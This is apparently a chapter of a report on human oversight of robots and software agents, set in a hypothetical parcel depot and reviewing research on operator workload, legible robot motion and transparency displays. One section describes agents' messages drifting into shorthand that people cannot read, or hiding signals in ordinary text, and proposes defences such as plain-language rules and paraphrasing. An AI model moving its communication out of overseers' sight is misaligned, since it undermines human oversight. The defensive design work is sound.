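The estimates averaged 47 over twelve shifts. Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, and it did so at least once in eight of the shifts. However, only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 per cent, were in overload, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The worst period was those first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and 16 per cent of estimates were in overload. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders still completed their missions.

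The "Yes!" needs qualification. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. After the visitors left on 16 November, the team added 30 simulated vehicles to the real ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. That total counts every vehicle used, so fewer may have been active at once. Other people swapped batteries, watched for accidents and ran the communications.

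The workload estimates are rough too. The algorithm was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model for visual workload, although they expected visual workload to be one of the main burdens of the job.

The experimenter's regular questions were about how the commanders felt, not about where a given robot was going or why. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that a commander knows what each robot is doing, although it is good evidence that a highly trained person can direct a large group of robots through a mission.

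The limited indirect evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in keeping track of individual robots. The highest workload estimate on 16 November came while the commander was trying to learn which vehicles were still blocked above the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their task or been knocked out by a simulated enemy. The longest overload of that shift, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the same commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Both moments come from one stressful shift, so they don't prove much.

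But the other commander's account points the same way. This commander felt "red lined" when they could no longer trust the software to choose vehicles. It was assigning both real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to select vehicles by hand. Group commands had kept the effort at O(1), but it returned to O(n) once the commander had to tell individual robots apart.

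The depot's supervisor would face the same change. She can send ten robots to clear a bay with one command, but if robot 7 stops halfway, that command won't help her understand why.

### The arithmetic of approvals

While robots take up an operator's time by getting stuck, software agents often do so by asking for permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that the program running a language-model agent can include approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person before continuing.

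Even a few agents can send more requests than one person can review. Suppose each of the depot's five dispatch agents sends 12 requests an hour and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to review one:

5 agents × 12 requests × 1.5 minutes = 90 minutes of work per hour

Even if she did nothing else, she would get through only 40 of the 60 requests each hour, so 160 would be waiting after an eight-hour shift. To keep up, she would have to cut each review to a minute, which would leave her no time for the robots.

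If she reviews only the riskiest fifth, she has 12 requests an hour and 18 minutes of work, which fits the limit in the sample requirement. Whether she can also look after 20 robots depends on how often they need help. If each robot works unattended for 57 minutes, waits 2 minutes for help and takes 1 minute to help, the robots add 20 minutes of work an hour. Her total of 38 minutes is 63 per cent of her time, just under the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer. If each robot needs help after 9 minutes instead, the robots alone would require 100 minutes of work an hour.

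Hourly totals also don't show that requests bunch together. If requests arrive at random, someone who spends 18 minutes of each hour on reviews has a 30 per cent chance of being in the middle of one when the next request arrives. If the depot's two-minute hold on a risky action runs out while she is busy, the van leaves before anyone has judged whether it should. The hold should therefore last until she answers, although some vans will then leave late.

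### What it costs to lighten the load

Sorting requests by risk, as the Gradient Institute's report recommends, saves more time than any other measure at the depot, but it leaves 48 requests an hour to automated rules. If the rules get one in a hundred wrong, the depot makes about four mistakes per shift that no person had a chance to stop. Checking a random four of the 48 each hour would add 6 minutes and bring the supervisor's total to 44, slightly over the 70 per cent mark. She would find one of the mistakes about every three shifts, which is enough to reveal over a few weeks that the rules are letting errors through, but not to prevent them.

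The sorting must also use facts the agent can't influence. Reading a payment's amount from the payment system is safer than asking the dispatch agent how risky its request is, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the risk.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested reviewing related requests together. This saves the supervisor from having to work out the context again for each one. If a carrier cancels six collections, she can look into the reason once. But the first request has to wait for the sixth, and a mistake about the reason affects all six decisions.

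A second reviewer would halve the queue but would add another salary and require some coordination. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders shared the swarm, each taking one side of the town. They could talk to each other, but neither could see the tactic the other was preparing until it was sent. The log also didn't record which commander issued each tactic. With a log like that at the depot, an investigator couldn't tell who approved a payment, so a second reviewer needs a separate login and a clear share of the requests.

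The Gradient report proposes measuring how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each, which is easy if the approval software records the times. A manager can use these measures to spot when the load is too high, but they need interpreting. If the average review falls from 90 seconds to 20, the supervisor may have become quicker at familiar cases or may have stopped reading them. And if she knows her manager is watching the average, she can raise it by leaving a request open while she does something else.

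## Designing agents whose actions people can read

A supervisor spends part of their time on an agent working out what it is doing. Designers can shorten that time by making the agent's behaviour easier to read. The six workers on the depot floor depend on this most, because they have no screen and about two seconds to tell where a robot will go next, using only how it moves.

### Legible and predictable motion

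*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often treat as one. Legible motion quickly makes the robot's goal clear to an observer, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Handwriting, too, can be predictable without being legible. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but anyone opening a friend's diary would expect the usual scrawl.

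A robot driving straight towards the only door in sight is both legible and predictable. Trouble starts when there are several possible goals close together. Suppose a depot robot is taking a parcel to bay A, which is next to bay B, and a worker thinks the two bays equally likely. Dragan and colleagues model her reasoning with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

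P(goal) is how likely she thought the goal before the robot moved. P(path so far | goal) is how likely the robot would be to take this path if it had that goal. A direct path has a likelihood of 0.5 if the robot is going to A and 0.4 if it is going to B, since almost the same line leads to both. Her two starting probabilities are equal and cancel out:

P(A | direct path) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 56%

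If the robot swings wide on A's side, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.02:

P(A | exaggerated path) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02) = 91%

The exaggerated path is less predictable, because a robot going to A is less than half as likely to take it as the direct path. But a robot going to A is ten times as likely to take the exaggerated path as a robot going to B, compared with 1.25 times for the direct path, and the worker's confidence depends only on that ratio.

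To calculate likelihoods for a real path, the model assumes that people expect robots to be efficient. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the likelihood falls exponentially with the extra cost of reaching a goal that way:

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest way on to the goal − cheapest way from the start

Suppose both bays were 10 metres away at the start. The robot has driven 6 metres, and is now 5 metres from A and 7 from B. Its route adds 1 metre to the trip to A, or 3 metres to the trip to B. If each extra metre makes a path e times less likely, this path is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under A, so the worker should be 88 per cent sure of A. A path's legibility score is the probability she gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement. The early part counts for more, because she gains little from learning the goal once the robot has arrived.

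In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested this on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object was the goal.

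Both predictions held on average. People rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale of how well it matched their expectations. The exaggerated path scored higher for quick, correct guesses, at 6.75 against 5.73. Random guessing would score about 2.5. But both effects were small, each explaining about 2 per cent of the variation.

The direct path was also no more predictable than the exaggerated one when HERB was reaching. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, and got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object on a direct path, another that it would move one joint at a time, and another that it would grasp the bottle from above. For the human arm, the researchers count the difference in predictability as support, although the p-value is 0.28, far from significant. Only the results for the dot are clear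 evidence that people expect the path rated predictable by the model, and the depot's robots are more like HERB than like a dot.

### How far to exaggerate

Someone who saw a robot swing very wide would probably think it was broken, but in the two-goal model more exaggeration is always clearer. Under that model, a path with a likelihood of 0.01 under A and 0.0001 under B would make the worker 99 per cent sure of A, even though the path is unlikely under both goals.

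The model can't represent this because it has only two explanations. Suppose the worker starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot is faulty or on some other errand, and splits the rest equally between A and B. Suppose also that such a robot would take any of these paths with a likelihood of 0.05. After the moderate detour, she is still 87 per cent sure of A. After the extreme one, she is only 47 per cent sure of A and thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that the robot is faulty or on another errand.

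Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how inefficient a path may become for the sake of legibility, and call the permitted range a trust region. To find where that range should end, they showed people seven paths for the dot, from direct to wildly exaggerated, and analysed 297 responses. Legibility rose at first, then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly, apparently because people who saw the extreme paths either guessed at once or waited until the end.

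So the researchers showed 90 other people only the first half of a path. Compared with those who saw a moderate path, those who saw the most exaggerated one believed much more strongly that the robot was going to neither object (p < 0.001), and they were less confident about its goal. The 2014 article prints a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence, but this is probably a misprint because it doesn't fit the test statistic beside it.

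*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) found a similar plateau in a simulated task where a person steers a robot that guesses her goal and helps her reach it. Legible motion is exaggerated to show her which goal the robot has inferred. People identified that goal correctly in 54 of 100 trials with ordinary assistance, 96 with moderate legibility and 99 with high legibility. They also steered less with legible motion, and the moderate and high levels did not differ significantly. The paper advises against maximising legibility alone.

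The useful amount of exaggeration depends on the layout. The closer together two goals are, the further the robot has to swing to show which one it is heading for. With three goals in a row, the direct path is the most legible way to the middle one, because a swerve to either side suggests the robot is heading for a neighbouring goal. Dragan and Srinivasa also show a simulated case in which the legible path runs much closer to an obstacle than the efficient one. At the depot that obstacle could be a person, so the designers should set a minimum distance from people before they make any path more legible. Moving the bays apart may make the robots easier to read than exaggerated driving does.

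### Choosing what the motion should reveal

In a corridor, a robot's destination is usually obvious, because an efficient path to one end can't also lead to the other. But someone walking towards the robot still needs to know which side it will pass on.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot repeatedly came the other way. In some trials the robot's motion signalled its destination, and in others it signalled the side it would pass on. People walked more smoothly when it signalled the side, particularly if it updated its choice as they approached. They also found that robot more competent and less mentally and physically demanding.

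The depot's requirement for workers should therefore specify what "where it will go next" means. A worker in an aisle needs to know which side the robot will take, while the supervisor is more likely to need to know which bay it is going to.

Workers are also often looking at something else. Goyal and colleagues represent this inattention with a number, λ. The higher it is, the less certain the observer's beliefs are. Doubling λ replaces the ratio between two likelihoods with its square root. In the example with two bays, this leaves a distracted worker 53 per cent sure of A if the path is direct and 76 per cent sure if it is exaggerated.

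In a second study, with 45 participants, legible motion still helped people walk smoothly when they were distracted, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this. Ratings alone may miss a real benefit, so a depot that tests its robots should also record how people move around them.

### Acting as expected or correcting the expectation

A supervisor often has to understand a whole plan, such as the order in which a robot visits several aisles, and she may see only parts of it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a version of legibility that models what the observer's sensors let her see and allows a plan to leave a set number of goals possible. For instance, if the supervisor sees only a scan each time a robot enters an aisle, a designer could require that the first three scans rule out all but two bays.

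Knowing the goal doesn't always make a plan understandable. Suppose the supervisor knows that robot 7 is going to bay A. On her map, the quickest route is through aisle 3, which takes 60 seconds. But the robot's camera has detected trolleys there, which raise the time to 120 seconds, so aisle 5 is now quickest at 80 seconds. If the robot turns into aisle 5, the detour will look pointless to the supervisor, and she may stop the robot.

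One remedy is explicable planning, in which the agent chooses a plan close to what the observer expects, even if another would be better. Robot 7 takes aisle 3, as the supervisor expects, and arrives 40 seconds later than it could have, which adds up to 20 minutes over 30 trips. The supervisor isn't puzzled, but her map stays wrong, and she may send other robots into the same aisle. Explicable planning also can't help if the plan she expects is impossible or dangerous. And the designers need to know what she expects, which is hard to find out if people differ as much as the five who imagined HERB's movements.

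Another remedy, model reconciliation, corrects the observer's picture of the agent or its surroundings so that the plan makes sense to her. Robot 7 takes aisle 5 and sends the supervisor a message that aisle 3 now takes 120 seconds because of trolleys. To choose this message, the software compares the robot's model of the depot with an estimate of the supervisor's. The two models may differ in a hundred details, but most don't affect the route, so the software looks for the smallest correction to her model that would make aisle 5 the sensible choice for her too.

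This saves the robot time but takes up the supervisor's. One message is enough if the trolleys stay all day. But if conditions change on every trip, 20 robots making 30 trips each could send 600 messages in a shift, which would take her 50 minutes to read at five seconds each.

Model reconciliation can also lead her to believe something false. If the camera misidentified a shadow as trolleys, the message makes a bad plan look reasonable, and she may let the robot continue when she would otherwise have stepped in. The message should therefore include its evidence, such as a picture and the time, and she needs a way to correct the robot's model.

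At the depot, it would make sense for a robot to act as the supervisor expects when this adds only a few seconds and her mistake affects nothing else. When the delay is longer, or when she might base another decision on the same mistaken belief, an explanation is worth her time.

### When the observers are other agents

Agents that work together also have to infer each other's goals, and researchers have tried to make that easier with legible behaviour. In *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In their main task, two agents have to meet at one of a maze's four exits. Only the leader knows which exit, so the follower has to work it out from the leader's moves.

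An example in the paper shows why a detour can save time. If the leader takes its shortest route, its first five steps could lead to either of two exits. The follower trails behind, and the pair needs 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but less ambiguous route, the follower can take a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

The leader learns such routes because it receives a bonus whenever a move brings the follower's estimated belief closer to the truth. Without the bonus, the follower guessed the exit correctly less than 70 per cent of the time and needed nearly half the run to do so. With a large enough bonus, its accuracy approached 100 per cent and the time it needed almost halved. The best version scored 0.89 overall on the task, against 0.54 for the best of five standard learning methods.

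However, raising the bonus to ten times its best value made the team's score significantly worse, although the follower's guesses kept improving. Liu and colleagues think the leader was emphasising signalling too much. The gain also depended on the learning method. With one alternative, the bonus raised the team's success rate only from 15 to 20 per cent.

In another task, three agents had to reach one of six landmarks. Only the first agent knew which one, the second could watch only the first, and the third could watch only the second. The best version with the bonus scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best standard method. The standard methods also had no way of recognising another agent's goal, so the difference isn't due to legibility alone. Liu and colleagues designed both tasks to make legibility matter, and they say they don't know how well the approach would work elsewhere.

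Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, made a cleaner comparison by pairing the same kind of follower with either a legible leader or one that simply acted optimally, using the same starting positions in both cases. In a foraging task, the leader and follower had to work together to collect each of six food items, in an order that only the leader knew. They ran 250 simulations for each leader on each of seven grid sizes.

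Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two the difference was about one step, such as 38 instead of 39. The follower also identified the next item sooner. It saved up to about a step per item on the smaller grids, and between 8 and 17 steps on the larger ones. (The paper calls this significant for every grid, but its p-value for the smallest is 0.08.)

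Legibility helped less when there were opponents. In a pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that always fled. On the smallest grid, the team with a legible leader took about 90 steps and the team with an optimal leader about 113, but on the two larger grids the teams did not differ significantly. Faria and colleagues suggest that an optimal leader's more direct pursuit gives the prey less chance to cluster, which cancels out the advantage of legibility. They propose that leaders switch to direct behaviour when the prey begin to gather.

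The depot has a similar problem with outside carriers. If a dispatch agent's behaviour reveals how urgently it needs a van, a carrier's agent may raise the price. The dispatch agent should therefore tell the supervisor what it intends to do through a channel the carrier can't see.

The observers in both studies were software agents, not people, so operators can draw only limited conclusions from them. The followers in the maze and in Faria and colleagues' tasks used Bayes' rule to infer goals, much as the theory of legible behaviour assumes. People may expect something quite different, as they did with HERB. A detour that informs the following robot may also look pointless to a supervisor who sees only a few scans.

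Agents may learn to be clear only to each other unless the designer includes people among the observers. Liu and colleagues allow an agent to give different weights to different observers, so that it signals most clearly to those who matter most for the task. They use the weights to favour the most useful teammates, but a designer could give some weight to a model of the supervisor.

### Keeping agents' messages readable

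Agents that communicate in words can explain their goals directly, but they can also save effort by leaving things out. On Monday, one of the depot's dispatch agents might write to another: "Please hold van 3 at bay A until 14:20, because the carrier has not confirmed the collection." By Friday, it might write only "V3 A 1420 nc". If the receiving agent has the earlier messages in its context, it can still understand the whole message. The supervisor, who hasn't read them, can probably guess the van and the time but not the reason.

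Shorter messages are more efficient because a language model takes time and computing power to produce each word and can read only a limited amount of text at once. Further training may strengthen the habit of writing them if it rewards agents only for completing the task. The reward then depends on whether the receiving agent responds correctly, not on whether a person could follow the exchange.

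Messages could therefore become unreadable to people without any agent trying to conceal anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes this drift among the failures it examines. Agents might also hide signals in ordinary-looking text, which is a separate danger.

The argument is a prediction, not a measured trend. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which gives them a strong tendency to write in ways people can read. But the Gradient report cautions that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. Reading agents' messages and reading a model's chain of thought may be among these techniques.

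The simplest countermeasure is to require agents to write to one another in plain language. At the depot, every request could be required to state in full sentences what the sender wants, by when, why and on whose authority. Software can reject a message that omits any of these or uses an unapproved abbreviation. The supervisor won't read most messages, but she can understand any she does read without reconstructing a week of earlier exchanges.

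The rule makes messages longer, so the agents are slower and cost more to run. It also controls wording more reliably than meaning. If two agents came to use "please confirm at your convenience" to mean "cancel the booking", the message would pass every check and mislead anyone who read it.

Paraphrasing can catch some of these private meanings. A separate model rewrites each message in different words before the receiving agent sees it. An ordinary request still works, because "hold van 3 until 14:20" and "don't let van 3 leave before 14:20" lead to the same action, but a private convention that depends on an exact phrase is likely to break. If the agents do their job as well with rewritten messages as with the originals, their coordination probably doesn't depend on special wording. If they do much worse, someone should find out why.

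The cause may simply be a mistake in the paraphrase. Confusing "hold for 20 minutes" with "hold until 20 past", for example, could delay a van by half an hour. The rewriting model should leave names, numbers and times unchanged, and the depot should keep both versions so that an investigator can see which one the receiving agent acted on. Paraphrasing also won't remove a convention that depends on the content of the messages rather than their wording. Two agents might always treat the first van in a list as the most urgent, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve the order.

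Neither measure guarantees that a person understands the messages, so the depot should check this directly. Each month, someone who doesn't work with the dispatch agents could read 50 randomly chosen messages and write down what the receiving agent should do next. The manager would compare these answers with what the agents did. If the reader interprets 45 messages correctly in January but only 30 in June, the agents' language has probably drifted, even if every van has left on time. The manager could then tighten the message rules, or restart the agents without their earlier exchanges so that they have to spell things out again.

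## Displays that show what an agent is doing, why, and what comes next

The depot's supervisor follows 20 robots and five dispatch agents on a screen. She is rarely close enough to a robot to read its movements and has no time to read most of the agents' messages, so what she understands depends largely on what the designer chose to display. Researchers use the term "transparency" for how far an agent or its display makes the agent's actions, reasons and expected results available to a person.

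### Three levels of information

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) worked out what a display must show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. In their SAT model, level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it is taking or proposing. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

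Much of the research on the model used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and finds its own way to a rally point. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews three research programmes based on the model, describes the mule's display. The table compares this display with an invented one for the depot's robot 7, which has turned into aisle 5 to avoid trolleys.

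| Level | The mule's display | A display for robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what it is doing | Its position, goal and resource levels, and what it has detected the soldiers doing | Taking a parcel to bay A through aisle 5 |
| 2: why | The main motive behind its plan, such as saving time | Trolleys are blocking aisle 3 |
| 3: what comes next | When it expects to arrive, and with what resources | Arriving at 14:12 with 40% battery |
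| 3: how certain that is | A halo around the icon for any doubtful information | May be as late as 14:15 |

Displays can show an agent's reasons with graphics as well as text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for several vehicles in which a larger icon means that a vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more solid one means that it is better equipped for the task. An operator can see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. In another example, blocks of colour show the fuel each plan would use, and blocks that would take the vehicle below its refuelling line turn red.

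In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but a display can omit a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also do not expect more transparency to produce more trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

These levels, like Endsley's, leave out authority and omissions. The mule's display doesn't show a soldier whether anyone authorised a detour or which tasks the mule has left undone.

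### Information in both directions

The 2018 article extends the model so that the operator also informs the agent. They share goals, reasoning and predictions with each other, and the agent shows which tasks it treats as its own, which it leaves to the operator and which need both. This partly answers the question of authority.

In one example from the article, an agent's plan rests on three constraints. The operator tells it to ignore one of them because she has read intelligence reports that the agent can't access. Without an explanation of the plan, she might never have realised that an unimportant constraint was shaping it. At the depot, if the supervisor knows that someone moved the trolleys five minutes ago, she can delete them from robot 7's map, and the robot plans again. Its route, the reason for that route and its arrival time all change, so the display has to update all three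 or it will show a new route with an old explanation.

This version of the model is mostly a proposal. The mule could show soldiers what it had detected them doing, but they could not correct it. The article leaves testing controls for making such corrections to a future study.

### What operators learn from a fuller display

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, gave 45 students one of three displays and asked them questions as a robotic mule travelled through six scenarios. The first display had four coloured icons for the state of the mule's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second also marked areas of the map that would help or hinder the mule, such as rough ground or jammed radio signals. The third added the mule's predicted state at the end of the route and showed which of the marked areas were uncertain.

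The researchers expected the students to answer better with each addition to the display. On the four questions they compared across all three displays, the students averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A combined test of the four questions found a significant difference (p = 0.014), but none of the follow-up comparisons did. The two fuller displays did not differ significantly from each other either (p = 0.978).

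The choice of questions explains much of this. Boyce and colleagues left out of the main comparison any question that students could not answer from the basic display, because including it seemed unfair. One of these was about why a resource had fallen. Students with the basic display scored 31 per cent on it, compared with 86 and 79 per cent for those with the other displays. The correct answer for them would have been "I don't know", so the low score suggests that many guessed, which operators should avoid doing. None of the eight questions was directly about what would happen next, although predictions were the main addition to the fullest display. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the extra information did little harm to people's grasp of the basics, but they only weakly support the conclusion that the displays were equally useful.

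The 2018 article reports a later experiment with the mule, in which each participant used four displays in turn while also watching for threats. Adding predictions to a display that already gave reasons helped people foresee the mule's future state. It also helped them understand the mule's reasons, perhaps because a prediction that the battery will run low helps explain the choice of a shorter route. The effect on understanding was modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation. The halos for uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not differ between displays.

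Students in imaginary scenarios may not behave like professionals at work. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), tested 34 nautical navigators on a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and shallow water. The navigators interpreted the system's output in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

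Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder, but with a more transparent display it no longer reduced how well they understood the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful with transparency where time is critical.

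### Whether they also decide better

An operator can understand an agent better and still make the same decisions. Two experiments in the IMPACT programme tested participants' decisions directly. A simulated planning agent recommended which uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission and which routes they should take, and students chose which plan to carry out.

Mercado and colleagues compared a display of an agent's basic plan with one that added reasons and one that also added predictions and their uncertainty. With the fullest display, students were best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its mistakes, and they took no longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and added uncertainty separately from the predictions. People again made the best decisions with the display that included uncertainty, and their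 workload did not rise, but they responded significantly more slowly.

Showing uncertainty thus helped with the planner but not with the mule, perhaps because the tasks differed. Someone deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs to know how uncertain it is, while someone tracking a vehicle has less use for that information.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied overreliance, which they call complacency. It means accepting an agent's action or answer when it is wrong. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town with the help of an agent called RoboLeader, while searching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from headquarters. In each of three half-hour missions, RoboLeader recommended six detours, two of them mistaken. Participants could spot the mistakes by combining the map with messages from headquarters,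 such as a report that a danger had passed.

Each of two experiments had 60 participants, split into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one hour. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and the explanations were longer because they covered both routes and how RoboLeader had weighed them.

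| Content of RoboLeader's message | Mistakes accepted, first experiment (of 6) | Mistakes accepted, second experiment (of 6) | Good advice rejected, second experiment (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, giving the reason cut the number of mistakes people accepted by almost two-thirds (p = 0.001), and adding the age of the information undid most of the gain (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected too much information to overwhelm people. But the age added only a few characters to the message, so ambiguity, which they also mention, seems the likelier cause. People could not tell from the message whether fog reported an hour ago was still there.

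In the second experiment, the differences between the groups were not significant. People who saw only the recommendation accepted just one mistake in six, which left little room for improvement. With groups of 20, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-to-large effects.

The better map seems to have helped more than the explanations. Among people who saw no reasons, those with hazards marked on both routes accepted 1.00 mistakes on average, compared with 3.25 for those with hazards marked on one. These figures come from separate experiments, though they used the same procedure and drew on the same university's pool of volunteers. People with hazards marked on both routes also took longer to decide about RoboLeader's mistakes, averaging 11 to 12 seconds instead of 3 to 4. The simulation paused while they decided, so the delay did no harm there, but it would at the depot.

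People in the second experiment also rejected between a quarter and a third of RoboLeader's good advice. They made about 13.3 correct decisions out of 18, compared with the 12 they would have made by accepting every recommendation. They would have fallen well short of the depot's sample requirement for its supervisor, both in stopping wrong actions and in allowing right ones.

### Does more transparency mean better performance?

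Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) write in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance in the mule and IMPACT experiments "consistently" improved as the agents became more transparent. This overstates the results even for those programmes, since Boyce and colleagues found no clear gain on the questions they compared, and the mule's halos brought no improvement. Their claim also leaves out RoboLeader, although Wright co-wrote the paper.

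*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, draws a more cautious conclusion from five early studies. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved operators' performance, but in some studies further information made it worse. Results for trust conflicted. In one IMPACT study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In a mule study, it rose when the display included the agent's reasoning, but not when uncertainty was added. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness.

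Later narrative reviews and meta-analyses, including one by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2020, are more favourable. They associate greater transparency with more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload. The evidence is fairly consistent on workload but not on decision time, since the students in Stowers's study and the navigators in van de Merwe's both slowed down.

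Averages across studies also combine different kinds of display. Boyce's experiment showed the agent's reasoning (level 2 information) as coloured areas on a map, the later experiment used an icon for the mule's main motive, and RoboLeader gave a short written message. A designer who reads that level 2 information improves performance still doesn't know which of these displays to build.

Defenders of the model have good replies to some of the mixed results. The 2018 article notes that the age of RoboLeader's information was ambiguous, and suggests that high transparency might work better with clearer information. It also proposes adjusting how much reasoning is shown to what each operator already knows. The original model never required all three levels, and Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 that extra information could add to workload. Defenders can also argue that performance and trust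 should sometimes move in opposite directions. In Wright's first experiment, the two groups that accepted more of RoboLeader's mistakes also reported more trust in it. The group that saw only the reason trusted it less, which was appropriate because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time.

However, the reply about ambiguity makes the claim that transparency helps almost impossible to refute. Chen and colleagues define transparency as the quality of an interface that enables an operator to comprehend the agent, so a confusing addition doesn't make a display more transparent. To test the claim, researchers would have to state before the experiment which additions count as transparency, and accept the result if those additions don't help.

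The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that operators decide better when a display gives them a usable fact that the decision depends on and that they could not easily get elsewhere. This would explain why reasons helped when RoboLeader's map was sparse and made little difference when it was full. Designers can apply this claim by checking whether an operator would ever act differently because of an item on the screen.

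### Choosing what to show

How much a display should show depends on the decision and the time available. A depot worker with two seconds needs to know where the robot is going, and an explanation would only delay her. A supervisor has 90 seconds to judge a dispatch agent's request, so the display can also give the reason and the expected result: "Release van 3 now, without four parcels, because the carrier closes early. The four will arrive tomorrow." If the extra text takes her 10 seconds to read, 12 requests an hour add 2 minutes of reading.

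If the display shows an operator too little, she will tend to approve nearly everything, including faults planted as a test. If it shows her too much, her decisions will slow down at first, then may become very fast because she has stopped reading. A manager should also count the good actions she blocks, since Wright's second experiment shows that people can catch most mistakes while rejecting a lot of sound advice.

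The wording matters as well as the amount. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones. At the depot, a descriptive message might be "trolleys are blocking aisle 3", and a prescriptive one "approve the route through aisle 5". The description also helps someone overseeing an agent because she can compare it with the camera picture.

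Designers must also decide whether to show reasons all the time or only when the operator asks for them. None of the experiments described here compared the two arrangements directly. Showing reasons on request keeps the screen clear, and the interfaces that the IMPACT programme developed for trained military staff let operators ask for more of the reasoning behind a plan. But Chen and colleagues point out that operators have to remember what they read in a menu after it closes, which adds to their workload. Operators also have to suspect a problem before they ask about it, and Cummings and Mitchell's drones lost the most time to problems that went unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to keep anything that should raise suspicion on screen, such as a changed goal or a late arrival, and to put the details behind a click.

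Designers can use the software's log to check whether this division works. If the supervisor approves 50 requests without once opening the reasons, they have no effect on her decisions, but if she opens them every time, they belong on the main screen.

Uncertainty is the hardest thing to display well, and Chen and colleagues found no agreement on the best method in the research they reviewed. People misjudge extreme probabilities in particular. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but it cuts expected failures from five in a hundred to one. Some researchers found that frequencies such as "5 in 100" help people reason about probabilities, while others found no improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, together with training. They cite an air traffic control experiment in which a graphic of the uncertainty around an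 aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability.

Graphics can also confuse operators. One design that Chen and colleagues discuss combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. They warn that operators would have to memorise too many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look almost the same. Colour is simpler, and in another study they cite, people who saw the reliability of each information source marked in green, yellow or red coped better with a demanding task than people who didn't. But Boyce's and Wright's teams screened their volunteers for colour blindness, and a depot that doesn't do the same should add a shape or a word to each colour.

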